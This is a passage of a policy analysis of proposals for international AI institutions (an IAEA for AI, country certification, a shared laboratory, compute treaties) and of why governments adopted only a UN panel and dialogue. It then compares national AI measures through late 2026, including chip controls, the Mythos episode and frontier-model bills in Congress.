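### Proposals from before ChatGPT

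Each of the seven functions had at least one proposal older than ChatGPT. In 2013 Grant Wilson suggested a treaty on emerging technologies, under which a panel of experts would decide whether there were reasonable grounds for concern about a line of research. If there were, states would have to regulate it or ban it for a time. *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (Chidambaram, 2017) proposed one regulator for every application of AI. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, later designed an agency around two prohibitions, one on weapons that kill without meaningful human control and one on AI that nobody could control or contain.

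In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi, a lawyer, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, made one of the more detailed early proposals. Their International Artificial Intelligence Organization would bring together governments, companies and academics to discuss AI policy and set standards. It would start informally, issue guidance instead of binding rules, and be based in a neutral country.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith were less sure than they had been two years earlier that the world needed a new organisation. They noted that the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI had all begun work on the subject, and that governments might give one of them the role instead. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) addressed its title question using the history of other international regimes. Specialists had therefore studied these questions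 for several years before 2023, but they spent much of that time on whether to create a new institution at all.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith also borrowed a way to measure how demanding an international arrangement is for governments, based on how precise its rules are, how binding they are, and whether a third party has the authority to interpret and apply them. An arrangement that scores high on all three is hard law.

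### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, and helps its members use nuclear technology for purposes such as energy and medicine. OpenAI's proposal of May 2023, signed by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for a similar international authority for AI. It would inspect AI systems, order audits, check that developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a model. It would cover only projects above some level of capability or computing power.

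That would be hard law on all three measures, but OpenAI offered only a concept, with no figure for the threshold, no voting rules, and no penalty for a country that turned inspectors away.

The idea nevertheless attracted powerful supporters. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted countries to ask the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. At a news conference in June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of an agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one. He also said the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening", according to the Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk*. Rishi Sunak reportedly planned to raise the idea of an international AI body, possibly based in Britain, with President Biden in Washington that month, but during the trip Britain announced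 a summit instead.

### Four bodies from DeepMind and its co-authors

In July 2023 a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities published a more careful set of options. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described four possible bodies and listed the weaknesses of each.

A Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. The IPCC's most recent assessment drew on 14,000 papers, but research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, and this shortage would leave more room for national politics. Ho and colleagues thought a smaller, less official panel might keep up better. Four months later, at Bletchley, governments commissioned a report from roughly that kind of panel.

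An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance. The least intrusive option was for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could also check national regulators, as the aviation body does, or, most intrusively, look for and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected the more intrusive options to be harder to agree on. They suggested rewarding members with access to advanced AI or computing power.

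A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI systems for countries that the market served badly. It could also use its models defensively, for instance to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. But a general-purpose model that can find flaws to fix can also help an attacker, so the Collaborative might spread the danger along with the benefits. Many countries would also lack the infrastructure and training to use what it offered.

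The fourth body, an AI Safety Project, would bring together leading researchers and give them the computing power and model access they need to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse.

These plans fall between a concept and a worked-out design. Ho and colleagues were specific about functions, but they left open whether the bodies should be new and did not claim to have found the best way to divide the work. According to the acknowledgements, a seminar discussed early work on the paper in September 2022, so part of the thinking is older than ChatGPT. The acknowledgements also name Jeff Alstott of RAND and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield. All four contributed to debates over national measures in 2023, so the failure of international proposals cannot be explained by a lack of awareness among people with access to officials.

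### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) was the most complete design of that summer. Its International AI Organization shares a name with Erdélyi and Goldsmith's but works differently. States would agree on standards for overseeing civilian AI, and each would set up its own regulator to apply them. The organisation would then check each country's oversight and certify the country if it met the standards. It would not license individual firms or projects.

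Other countries would enforce certification through trade. A member could ban imports from an uncertified country if the goods contained AI or their supply chain included AI from such a country. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names the international aviation and shipping organisations as models. In aviation, a country that fails to meet the standards can lose access to other countries' airspace, which gives its government a strong reason to comply.

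One advantage of the design over an IAEA for AI is that national regulators would do most of the monitoring, so a country would not have to give foreign inspectors access to its companies' secrets. The organisation would monitor directly only for governments that lacked the means to do it themselves. Two Microsoft employees helped write the report, which suggests that at least some people in the industry could accept the approach, though the report did not necessarily represent Microsoft's views.

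The trade ban seems the hardest part to put into practice. A customs officer can tell where a car comes from, but not whether its designers used an AI model from an uncertified country. The scheme would also need several large markets among its first members, because losing access to a few small ones would put little pressure on other countries. It covers only civilian AI, so a state could still build dangerous military systems.

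### A shared laboratory, or the only one

A "CERN for AI" has meant different things. Philipp Slusallek, a German AI researcher, wanted an open scientific collaboration that shared data and knowledge freely. LAION, a group that builds open AI datasets and models, asked the United States and its allies for a public supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Ho and colleagues' Safety Project would study how to prevent harm.

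Openness suits CERN because its discoveries have little immediate military or commercial value. Safety researchers, by contrast, may need to examine models that companies guard closely. Ho and colleagues warned that visiting scientists could copy a model or learn how to rebuild it, and that a new laboratory might draw safety experts away from the companies where they were most needed. For some safety research, such as designing tests, scientists need only to query a model. To study a model's inner workings they need its weights, but they could often use older models.

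Andrea Miotti, a campaigner on AI risk, took the idea much further. He proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would run the world's only advanced AI facility and release a breakthrough only after proving it safe. A global moratorium would stop everyone else from training systems with more than a set amount of compute.

MAGIC had a predecessor in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it never took effect. Daniel Dewey, who had earlier suggested a similar monopoly for AI, admitted that such a monopoly might be politically impossible. MAGIC would have required the American companies leading the field to hand over their most valuable work, and their government to give up a national advantage. It remained a concept, with no explanation of who would command the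 facility or how to make a reluctant power join.

### Treaties with compute limits

Other proposals would have capped or controlled training without creating a single laboratory. PauseAI, a campaign group, wanted an international agency to approve the deployment of models and every training run above a certain size. Oliver Guest, a researcher, proposed an agency that would verify compliance through mechanisms built into chips and on-site inspections. Both proposals were only concepts, although Guest's could draw on Yonadav Shavit's more detailed plan for chip logs.

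Few proposals included treaty text. Campaigners circulated a draft in 2023, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which included a global cap on training compute, but no government took it up. Researchers have continued to develop the approach, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the proposals and recommended a conditional AI safety treaty.

### What governments took up

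| Function | Readiness in 2023 | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Concept, with the IPCC as a close model | Partly adopted, as a UN scientific panel |
| Political agreement | Early design | Partly adopted, as a UN dialogue |
| Coordination of regulation | Worked-out design | No certifying body, though national AI institutes compare their testing methods |
| Enforcement | Concepts and at least one draft treaty | Not adopted |
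| Emergency response | Concept | Not adopted |
| Joint research | Concept | No global laboratory |
| Benefit sharing | Concept | Not adopted, though the UN chief has proposed a fund |

How fully a proposal had been developed is a poor guide to whether governments adopted it. They did not adopt the certification scheme, which was the most developed, but they did adopt a scientific panel when the idea was still little more than a comparison with the IPCC.

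The UN route was slow. Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and it published its final report in September 2024. That month governments adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* credits with providing the mandate for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel convened in February 2026, according to The Stack, and the dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Stack calls this "unprecedented speed" for the UN, though France and Canada had first suggested an IPCC for AI eight years earlier.

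The Center for AI and Digital Policy sent the advisory body a plan for an international panel. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), who belong to the Center, say the plan informed the body's recommendations. It may have, but the idea was already five years old and many others were promoting it. More importantly, the advisory body considered a stronger institution, an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and chose not to recommend one at that stage.

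By Erdélyi and Goldsmith's three measures, the panel and the Dialogue commit governments to almost nothing. The panel supplies evidence, and countries discuss it in the Dialogue. Neither body can issue a binding rule or decide whether a country has broken one.

Guterres said that 111 of the countries participating in the Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Maas and Villalobos write, however, that very large groups tend to agree slowly and on the least that everyone can accept.

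### Why they stopped there

Disagreement about the danger is the simplest explanation, but it does not account for the lack of benefit sharing, which a government can support without fearing AI. Ho and colleagues observed that even experts disputed whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. They doubted that countries would adopt an organisation's standards without a shared view of the risks. The United States and China both accepted at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, yet no inspectorate followed. However, a government can accept that a disaster is possible without believing that it is likely or close.

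Rivalry between the United States and China explains more. Each country would have to let outsiders examine a technology it regards as a source of national power, and the United States was already trying to slow China's progress by restricting chip sales. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

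Yet many proposals did not need China's participation. The US National Security Commission on AI had suggested a coalition of democracies in 2021, and a group at Stanford proposed a research institute for the United States and like-minded allies. The certification scheme could also have begun with a group of friendly countries. Ho and colleagues noted that a small group that wrote the rules first might find it harder to enlist others later. That was a reason to hesitate, but friendly governments rarely got far enough to decide whether to start without other countries. Rivalry therefore explains the absence of a global inspectorate better than it explains the absence of smaller institutions.

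A third obstacle is verification. A government will not limit its own developers if it suspects that a rival is training models in secret, and it may fear that inspectors will steal what they see. Supporters reply that frontier training needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that automated checks could confirm the size of a training run without exposing the model. These methods were unfinished in 2023. Training a model of a given ability also keeps getting cheaper, so an inspectorate would soon have to watch far more people. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost falls about tenfold every two years.

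Governments have signed treaties they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has been in force since 1975, and attempts to add a verification system have failed. Weak verification therefore cannot explain why there is no treaty on frontier AI at all, though it can explain why there is no strong one.

Critics also attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) argued that the conditions behind the IAEA were specific to the nuclear industry and might not apply to AI. Inspectors can measure uranium, whereas software is easy to copy, and billions of people already use AI. Kaushik and Korda, quoted by Maas and Villalobos, compared regulating AI indiscriminately to regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself". That is unfair to the better proposals, which covered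 only the largest systems. Ian Stewart thought the IAEA's advisory missions were a more useful model for AI than its inspections. These missions assess whether a country's regulations are ready for a nuclear programme.

These are good reasons to design an AI agency differently, but they do not explain the outcome well. Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal on aviation and shipping, and it had no more success than OpenAI's, which was modelled on the IAEA.

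The remaining explanation, that diplomats had nothing to sign, is true of most proposals, but a legal text only speeds up a decision that governments are already inclined to make. Drafting does take time. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began preparing its binding AI convention well before ChatGPT and opened it for signature in September 2024, and even that convention created no inspectorate. But the UN panel had no legal text in 2023 either, and governments had one written once they wanted the panel. The draft treaty with a compute cap had its articles ready and found no sponsor.

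The adopted functions differ most clearly from the rest in how little the most powerful countries have to give up. A panel and a forum take away none of their control and require very little money. Inspection and enforcement would limit their freedom, a joint laboratory would take over work their companies lead, and benefit sharing would require them to give up money or a technical advantage. National measures were also easier to adopt, since a treaty needs the consent of every country that matters to it.

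### The IAEA also began small

The history of the IAEA gives defenders of an AI agency a good reply to critics who call the idea unrealistic. The IAEA gained its present powers gradually. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only after governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Its verification powers became much stronger in 1997. An AI agency could likewise start with a modest task and grow as governments came to trust it.

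Sepasspour and Law, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, draw the opposite lesson from the same dates. They argue that if an AI agency took 40 years to acquire proper inspection powers, the powers would come far too late.

The early history of the IAEA also weakens the reply. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it took more than three years to open even though both the United States and the Soviet Union eventually supported it, so an equivalent for AI was never likely to appear in the thirteen months between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2023. But four years have now passed since that release, longer than the IAEA took to open, and the two leading AI powers have not agreed on even a small agency. The IAEA began with limited powers, but its members included the main rivals, and it offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The UN panel and Dialogue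 have wide membership but, so far, little to offer.

### The calls of 2026

Guterres has tried to change that in his last months in office. At the July Dialogue he announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building AI skills in poorer countries, according to Hickok and colleagues. He spoke about AI again in his final address to the General Assembly in September, as Slodkowski (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*.

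Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November in Barbados, at an AI safety summit that the UN held with the Barbadian government. He asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted it within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that the panel and the Dialogue should help countries agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

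The framework is closer to Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization than to the IAEA-style agency that Guterres favoured in 2023. It is still a concept, since "independent oversight" could mean anything from a yearly report to inspectors with legal powers.

Other leaders at the Barbados summit suggested ways to put pressure on companies. President Macron said in a video message that firms should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. Trager and colleagues had also proposed making market access conditional, but for countries. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make it a condition of sale that her government could shut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that several countries could share, a small version of benefit sharing.

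Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga put forward as a candidate to succeed Guterres, has revived the nuclear comparison. She told AFP in September that the world should regulate AI like nuclear weapons and that the United States and China had to reach an agreement, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She did not call for a new agency. Her friendship with President Trump might help her get a hearing in Washington, but he had just played down the risks of AI, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

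Rafael Grossi, whom Argentina had nominated for the same UN post, heads the IAEA itself. In July he said he was "not a big supporter" of what some people call AI governance (RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026)). He thought algorithms were too complex for anyone to put Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and pretend to govern them. RIA presented this in its headline as opposition to global control of AI, which goes a little further than his words. He did want some common criteria, and minimum guarantees from the leading companies, which he compared to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The comparison does not fit his argument well, because the IAEA's dealings with nuclear companies rest on agreements between governments.

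In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and stressed sharing the technology with developing countries. Andy Burnham is seeking a G20 agreement on human control of AI. Neither proposal would send inspectors into frontier AI laboratories.

Companies are less united than in 2023. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Support from some leading developers could make inspection easier to negotiate, but a government would still have to propose it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the request for a framework will pass to his successor before the next UN conference on AI in May 2027.

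## What the cases share and where they differ

Governments took eight years to turn the idea of an AI panel like the one on climate change into a UN body, whereas Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT four months after its release. Comparing the ten cases helps explain such differences. Two cases have two rows each in the table because their two parts turned out differently.

| Case | Main source | Readiness in November 2022 | Carrier | Legal force | Improvised part | State in early December 2026 |
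|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests and scaling policies | Tests of GPT-4; ARC Evals' proposal | Tests in use, scaling policies unwritten | ARC Evals, Anthropic | None at first, later state laws | None found | Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause; three states have passed laws on safety frameworks |
| Compute thresholds | Research on training compute; proposals of mid-2023 | Measure ready, legal threshold unwritten | RAND in the US, unknown in the EU | Binding | Perhaps the lower US threshold for biological models | In force in the EU and California, revoked federally |
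| White House commitments | The companies' own practice | Mostly in use | The seven signatories | None | List of products defining the frontier | Partly kept; six companies signed a new text in September |
| Executive Order 14110 | RAND's advice; a 1950 law | Choice of law outlined, reporting scheme unwritten | RAND | Binding | Probably the definition of a covered model | Revoked in January 2025 |
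| EU rules for general-purpose models | The EU's 2022 law on online platforms | Legal mechanisms ready, two tiers unwritten | Probably the Commission | Binding | Perhaps the figure of 10^25 | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Bletchley summit | OECD principles; an industry definition; the climate panel | Phrases ready, event unplanned | Sunak's organisers | None | Guest list; promise of further summits | Summits continue with less on safety |
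| AI safety institutes | Britain's Vaccine Taskforce; a 2021 paper on monitoring | Concept | Sunak, Clifford, Hogarth | None over companies | Terms of access to unreleased models | Both renamed and still testing |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | EU data protection law | Existing instrument | The regulator itself | Binding | None found | Ban ended within a month; a court annulled the later fine |
| China's generative AI rules | Its 2021 and 2022 algorithm rules | Existing instruments | The regulator itself | Binding | Use of a registry as a licence | In force |
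| Pause | The open letter | No legal text | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted | None | A lawsuit seeks something similar |
| Licensing | A 2021 agency blueprint | Agency a concept, licence unwritten | OpenAI, Microsoft, two senators | Not adopted | None | One new bill would create a licence |
| International institutions | The climate, nuclear and aviation bodies | Concepts and early designs | Academics, OpenAI, the UN chief | None | None found | A UN panel and forum without powers |

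In most rows, the general idea is older than ChatGPT, but the working design dates from 2023. Italy and China are exceptions because their regulators already had laws they could apply. The White House commitments are another, since they mostly described what the signatories already did.

Officials improvised mainly when deciding which models, companies or countries a measure would cover. The only other improvised features were Britain's terms for testing unreleased models and China's use of a registry as a licence. Both gave officials a chance to examine a model before the public could use it, so they matter more than most of the planned features.

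Every binding measure of 2023 used a legal route that already existed, whether a bill halfway through the EU's institutions, a Korean War statute, data protection law or China's earlier rules. The American state laws later broke this pattern. But there are only ten cases, and they overlap. Both Biden's order and the EU Act used compute thresholds, for instance, so some of the similarity between cases comes from copying.

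### Did the prepared parts last longer?

The prepared parts of these policies did not outlast the improvised ones, as they should have if preparation made policies durable. Biden's order is the clearest test because it combined a legal idea from 2021, a reporting scheme written in 2023 and definitions that officials probably improvised, and all three ended on the same day. In the EU, the compute threshold that negotiators chose late is in force, while the high-risk duties the Commission had prepared for years are postponed. The improvised arrangements in Britain and China are also still operating.

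Legal form is a better guide to which responses lasted, though it has exceptions. The EU's, China's and California's rules have survived, and Biden's executive order has not. But a court annulled Italy's legally binding fine, while the safety institutes and the summits survived without a statute behind them. Biden's order ended because the government changed, but Britain's institute received more money after a change of government, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause although no election had affected it.

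Legal form and politics explain the outcomes better together than separately. A measure was in danger when someone who disliked it could end it alone, as President Trump could with the order and Anthropic could with its own policy. Repealing the EU rules would take a majority in Parliament and agreement among member states. Trump could have closed the American institute too, but he found a use for it. This explanation is weaker for prediction, because it is much harder to tell in advance whether a new leader will find a body useful than to see it afterwards.

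Ideas often remained in use after the measures that contained them had ended. State law adopted the 10^26 threshold from the revoked order, and by 2026 Trump's officials had returned to testing before release.

### Why governments chose these ideas

Advance preparation explains fairly well how quickly policymakers acted. The two regulators that already had finished laws acted within months, while the senators who wanted licensing had no bill to vote on. Preparation is much less useful for explaining which ideas policymakers took up. The scheme for certifying countries was among the most developed proposals of 2023 but made no progress, while the British government requested scaling policies within weeks of the first one appearing.

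Access to officials explains whose drafts they used. RAND's part in Biden's order is the best-documented example. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, attributes both the British institute and the Bletchley summit to Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. He argues that politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI, and that the experts they wanted to explain it also brought proposals. By early 2025, in his account, politicians thought they understood AI, so advocates had to compete like any other lobby. Access was not enough, however, since Sam Altman did not get the licensing system he proposed despite a warm hearing in the Senate, and several people who shaped national measures also worked on the international proposals that failed.

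A third explanation is that governments adopted what large companies wanted. In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) apply Kingdon's framework to generative AI and treat ChatGPT's release as a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest technology firms. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three and argue that the firms act in all four, mainly in their own interest. In the problem stream, the firms influence which issues people regard as problems through their platforms, their part in AI research and their hold on news media, according to DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*. For a 2026 follow-up, Taeihagh and his co-authors had expected more clashes between firms and governments but found a growing "symbiosis", according to NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*.

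The White House commitments fit this account closely, since the signatories helped write them and left out anything that any one of them would not accept. The state laws fit it too. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the large developers met White House officials in August 2026 about the voluntary testing framework, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the framework stayed private.

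The outcome on licensing could not have been predicted from company power, because companies had conflicting interests. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing, while Meta and the developers of open models had reason to resist it. In 2023 the companies that wanted no rule did better than those that wanted one, which suggests that the industry was better at blocking rules than at getting the rules it asked for.

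The technology industry could not always block regulation, either. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that the sector's EU lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. These budgets cover everything the sector lobbied on, so they only roughly measure its effort on the AI Act. Lobbyists weakened the act's rules for general-purpose models, but binding duties still passed. Taeihagh himself says that states are far from passive and that public backlash can still defeat the firms.

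The explanation that fits the most cases is that proposals fared better when they required little of anyone powerful. A declaration, a research institute, a set of promises and a UN panel required little, whereas a pause, a licence or an inspectorate would have required a great deal. Leicht makes a related point about Congress, where an undemanding measure can pass quietly with votes from both parties, but a demanding one gives somebody a reason to make it a partisan fight. The EU's and China's rules are exceptions. In both places the authorities already had the means to impose demanding measures. The explanation also risks being circular, because people tend to judge how demanding a policy is by how hard its opponents fought.

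Cost and legal authority together best explain what governments adopted, though no single factor explains every case in the table. Access to officials best explains whose version governments used.

### Chip controls before ChatGPT

All ten cases come from a period of intense public attention, so they cannot show whether that attention was necessary. For comparison, American officials completed export controls restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release.

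Ben Buchanan, who became President Biden's AI adviser, described the history of the controls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026). He says he became convinced that computing power would be decisive between 2018 and 2020, when the scaling laws and GPT-3 appeared. In the summer of 2020 he published an article arguing that American policy should focus on computing power instead of data. Several others who wrote on the subject in 2019 and 2020, including Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, joined the White House with him in 2021. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, let them work on the controls while most of the government was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

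The government still did not act until the autumn of 2022. At one meeting somebody told Buchanan that he had worked out the theory but "what we're doing here is practice". Buchanan accepts that much of the delay was reasonable, since the measure would cut the world's most populous country off from an important technology and hurt Nvidia, a company then worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The group also justified the controls in a way that sceptics could accept without believing in superhuman AI, by pointing to the use of such chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking.

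So the prepared idea needed a change of administration, which brought its advocates into government, and an export control system that could act without Congress. Once they were in government, it did not need public attention. Kingdon counted a change of administration among the events that open a policy window, so the case fits his account better than a popular version in which only a public shock can open one. The case also counts against company interests and low cost as general explanations, because the controls were expensive for one of America's most valuable companies.

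Buchanan is describing his own success, but the dates of his article and the controls are public. He also acknowledges faults, saying the group would have chosen a different measure of chip performance in 2022, the one officials adopted a year later, and would have restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that exports of chip-making equipment to China doubled after the controls began. Enforcement fell to the chronically underfunded Bureau of Industry and Security, which would later have received Biden's AI reports.

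Years of preparation produced a strong rule with weak enforcement. In the first week of December 2026, both houses of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### Did advocates act too early?

The chip controls met little public opposition, partly because few people were paying attention. The advocates of 2023 worked in public, and Leicht argued in December 2024 that they had used their opportunity too soon. A law against future dangers immediately adds paperwork and reporting without noticeably improving anyone's life, so advocates had to describe vivid disasters to win support. Officials remembered the disasters but not the qualifications, and the advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that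 current models added little to the risk of biological weapons.

He also thought the early fights had helped the other side organise. Many critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, kept opposing it after its sponsor made real concessions, and by the end they knew one another and which attacks worked. In Europe, safety advocates had to defend the whole AI Act to save the part they cared about, which tied them to provisions that industry and the right disliked. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a post in a series on AI governance, makes the stronger claim that Biden's adoption of the proposals was alone enough to turn Republicans against them.

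Events in the year after Leicht wrote gave his view a good deal of support. Trump revoked Biden's order, and Vice President Vance said in Paris that he was "not here to talk about AI safety". TechCentral.ie describes an industry campaign to stop states passing AI laws and a $100 million election fund for candidates friendly to AI.

The cause of this opposition is less clear. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* lists changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of international rivalry among the possible reasons governments lost interest. All of these could have produced much the same result even if advocates had kept quiet in 2023. The opposition also lost some important fights. In July 2025 a Senate deal to block state AI laws collapsed. In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the newsletter's editor admitted that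 less than a day earlier he had complained in a post that safety groups kept losing every major policy fight. Another attempt to block state laws failed that autumn, and three states passed frontier-model laws.

Those who reject waiting say that a government cannot build institutions in the middle of an emergency. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warned that leaders who did nothing might have to act under intense time pressure without the infrastructure or trust they needed. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposed "radical optionality", which would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build institutions, channels of information and legal powers. That is close to Leicht's own advice to put institutions first. The main disagreement is over binding rules and whether danger will arrive slowly enough for governments to adopt them in time.

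Leicht acknowledged in 2024 that his argument was less persuasive if capabilities jumped suddenly. In early 2025 he wrote that waiting for a disaster was not a compelling strategy, because the first serious accident might be catastrophic.

### The test in 2026

In January 2026 Leicht predicted that Congress would be deadlocked until the midterm elections and would then have a short period in which it could act (*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*). He was right that Congress would pass nothing, but after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the executive branch could not wait for the elections.

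*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) describes what followed. On 2 June Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off all access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a public model derived from it. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. Rinehart calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime", with secret standards and no clear way to contest a decision.

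This is strong evidence for the reply to Leicht. The danger became clear within weeks, and the government had no agreed procedure for it, so officials used an old power designed for something else, much as Italy's regulator had in 2023. Just Security adds that Washington depended on a company it had declined to regulate and was openly quarrelling with. Mythos was also a fairly easy case, because software companies with early access to the model could fix flaws in their software in a few weeks, whereas vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to prepare.

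That comparison comes from *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), which urged the government to hire technical staff and develop tests for open models before the next shock. Leicht had always favoured institutions, but by July he was also arguing against delay. He and Phillips-Robins judged that neither the government nor outside evaluators could yet test models at scale before release. They recommended starting with the federal testing centre that began as Biden's safety institute, which they called the government's deepest store of AI expertise. Some of what advocates built in 2023 was therefore useful when the danger came, but there was too little of it.

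The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that early advocacy created lasting opposition. Trump's administration went from attacking Biden's approach to restricting models itself. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). That body has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Still, the resistance to binding law that Leicht described had not disappeared. When the White House presented its September accord, Vance praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

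By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier models. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. One of its three sponsors is a Republican, which is some evidence, though weak, that the partisan label can fade.

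Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Mythos went from announcement to a government ban in about ten weeks. If a legislature waits until a danger is obvious, officials will therefore probably have to respond first with the powers they already have.
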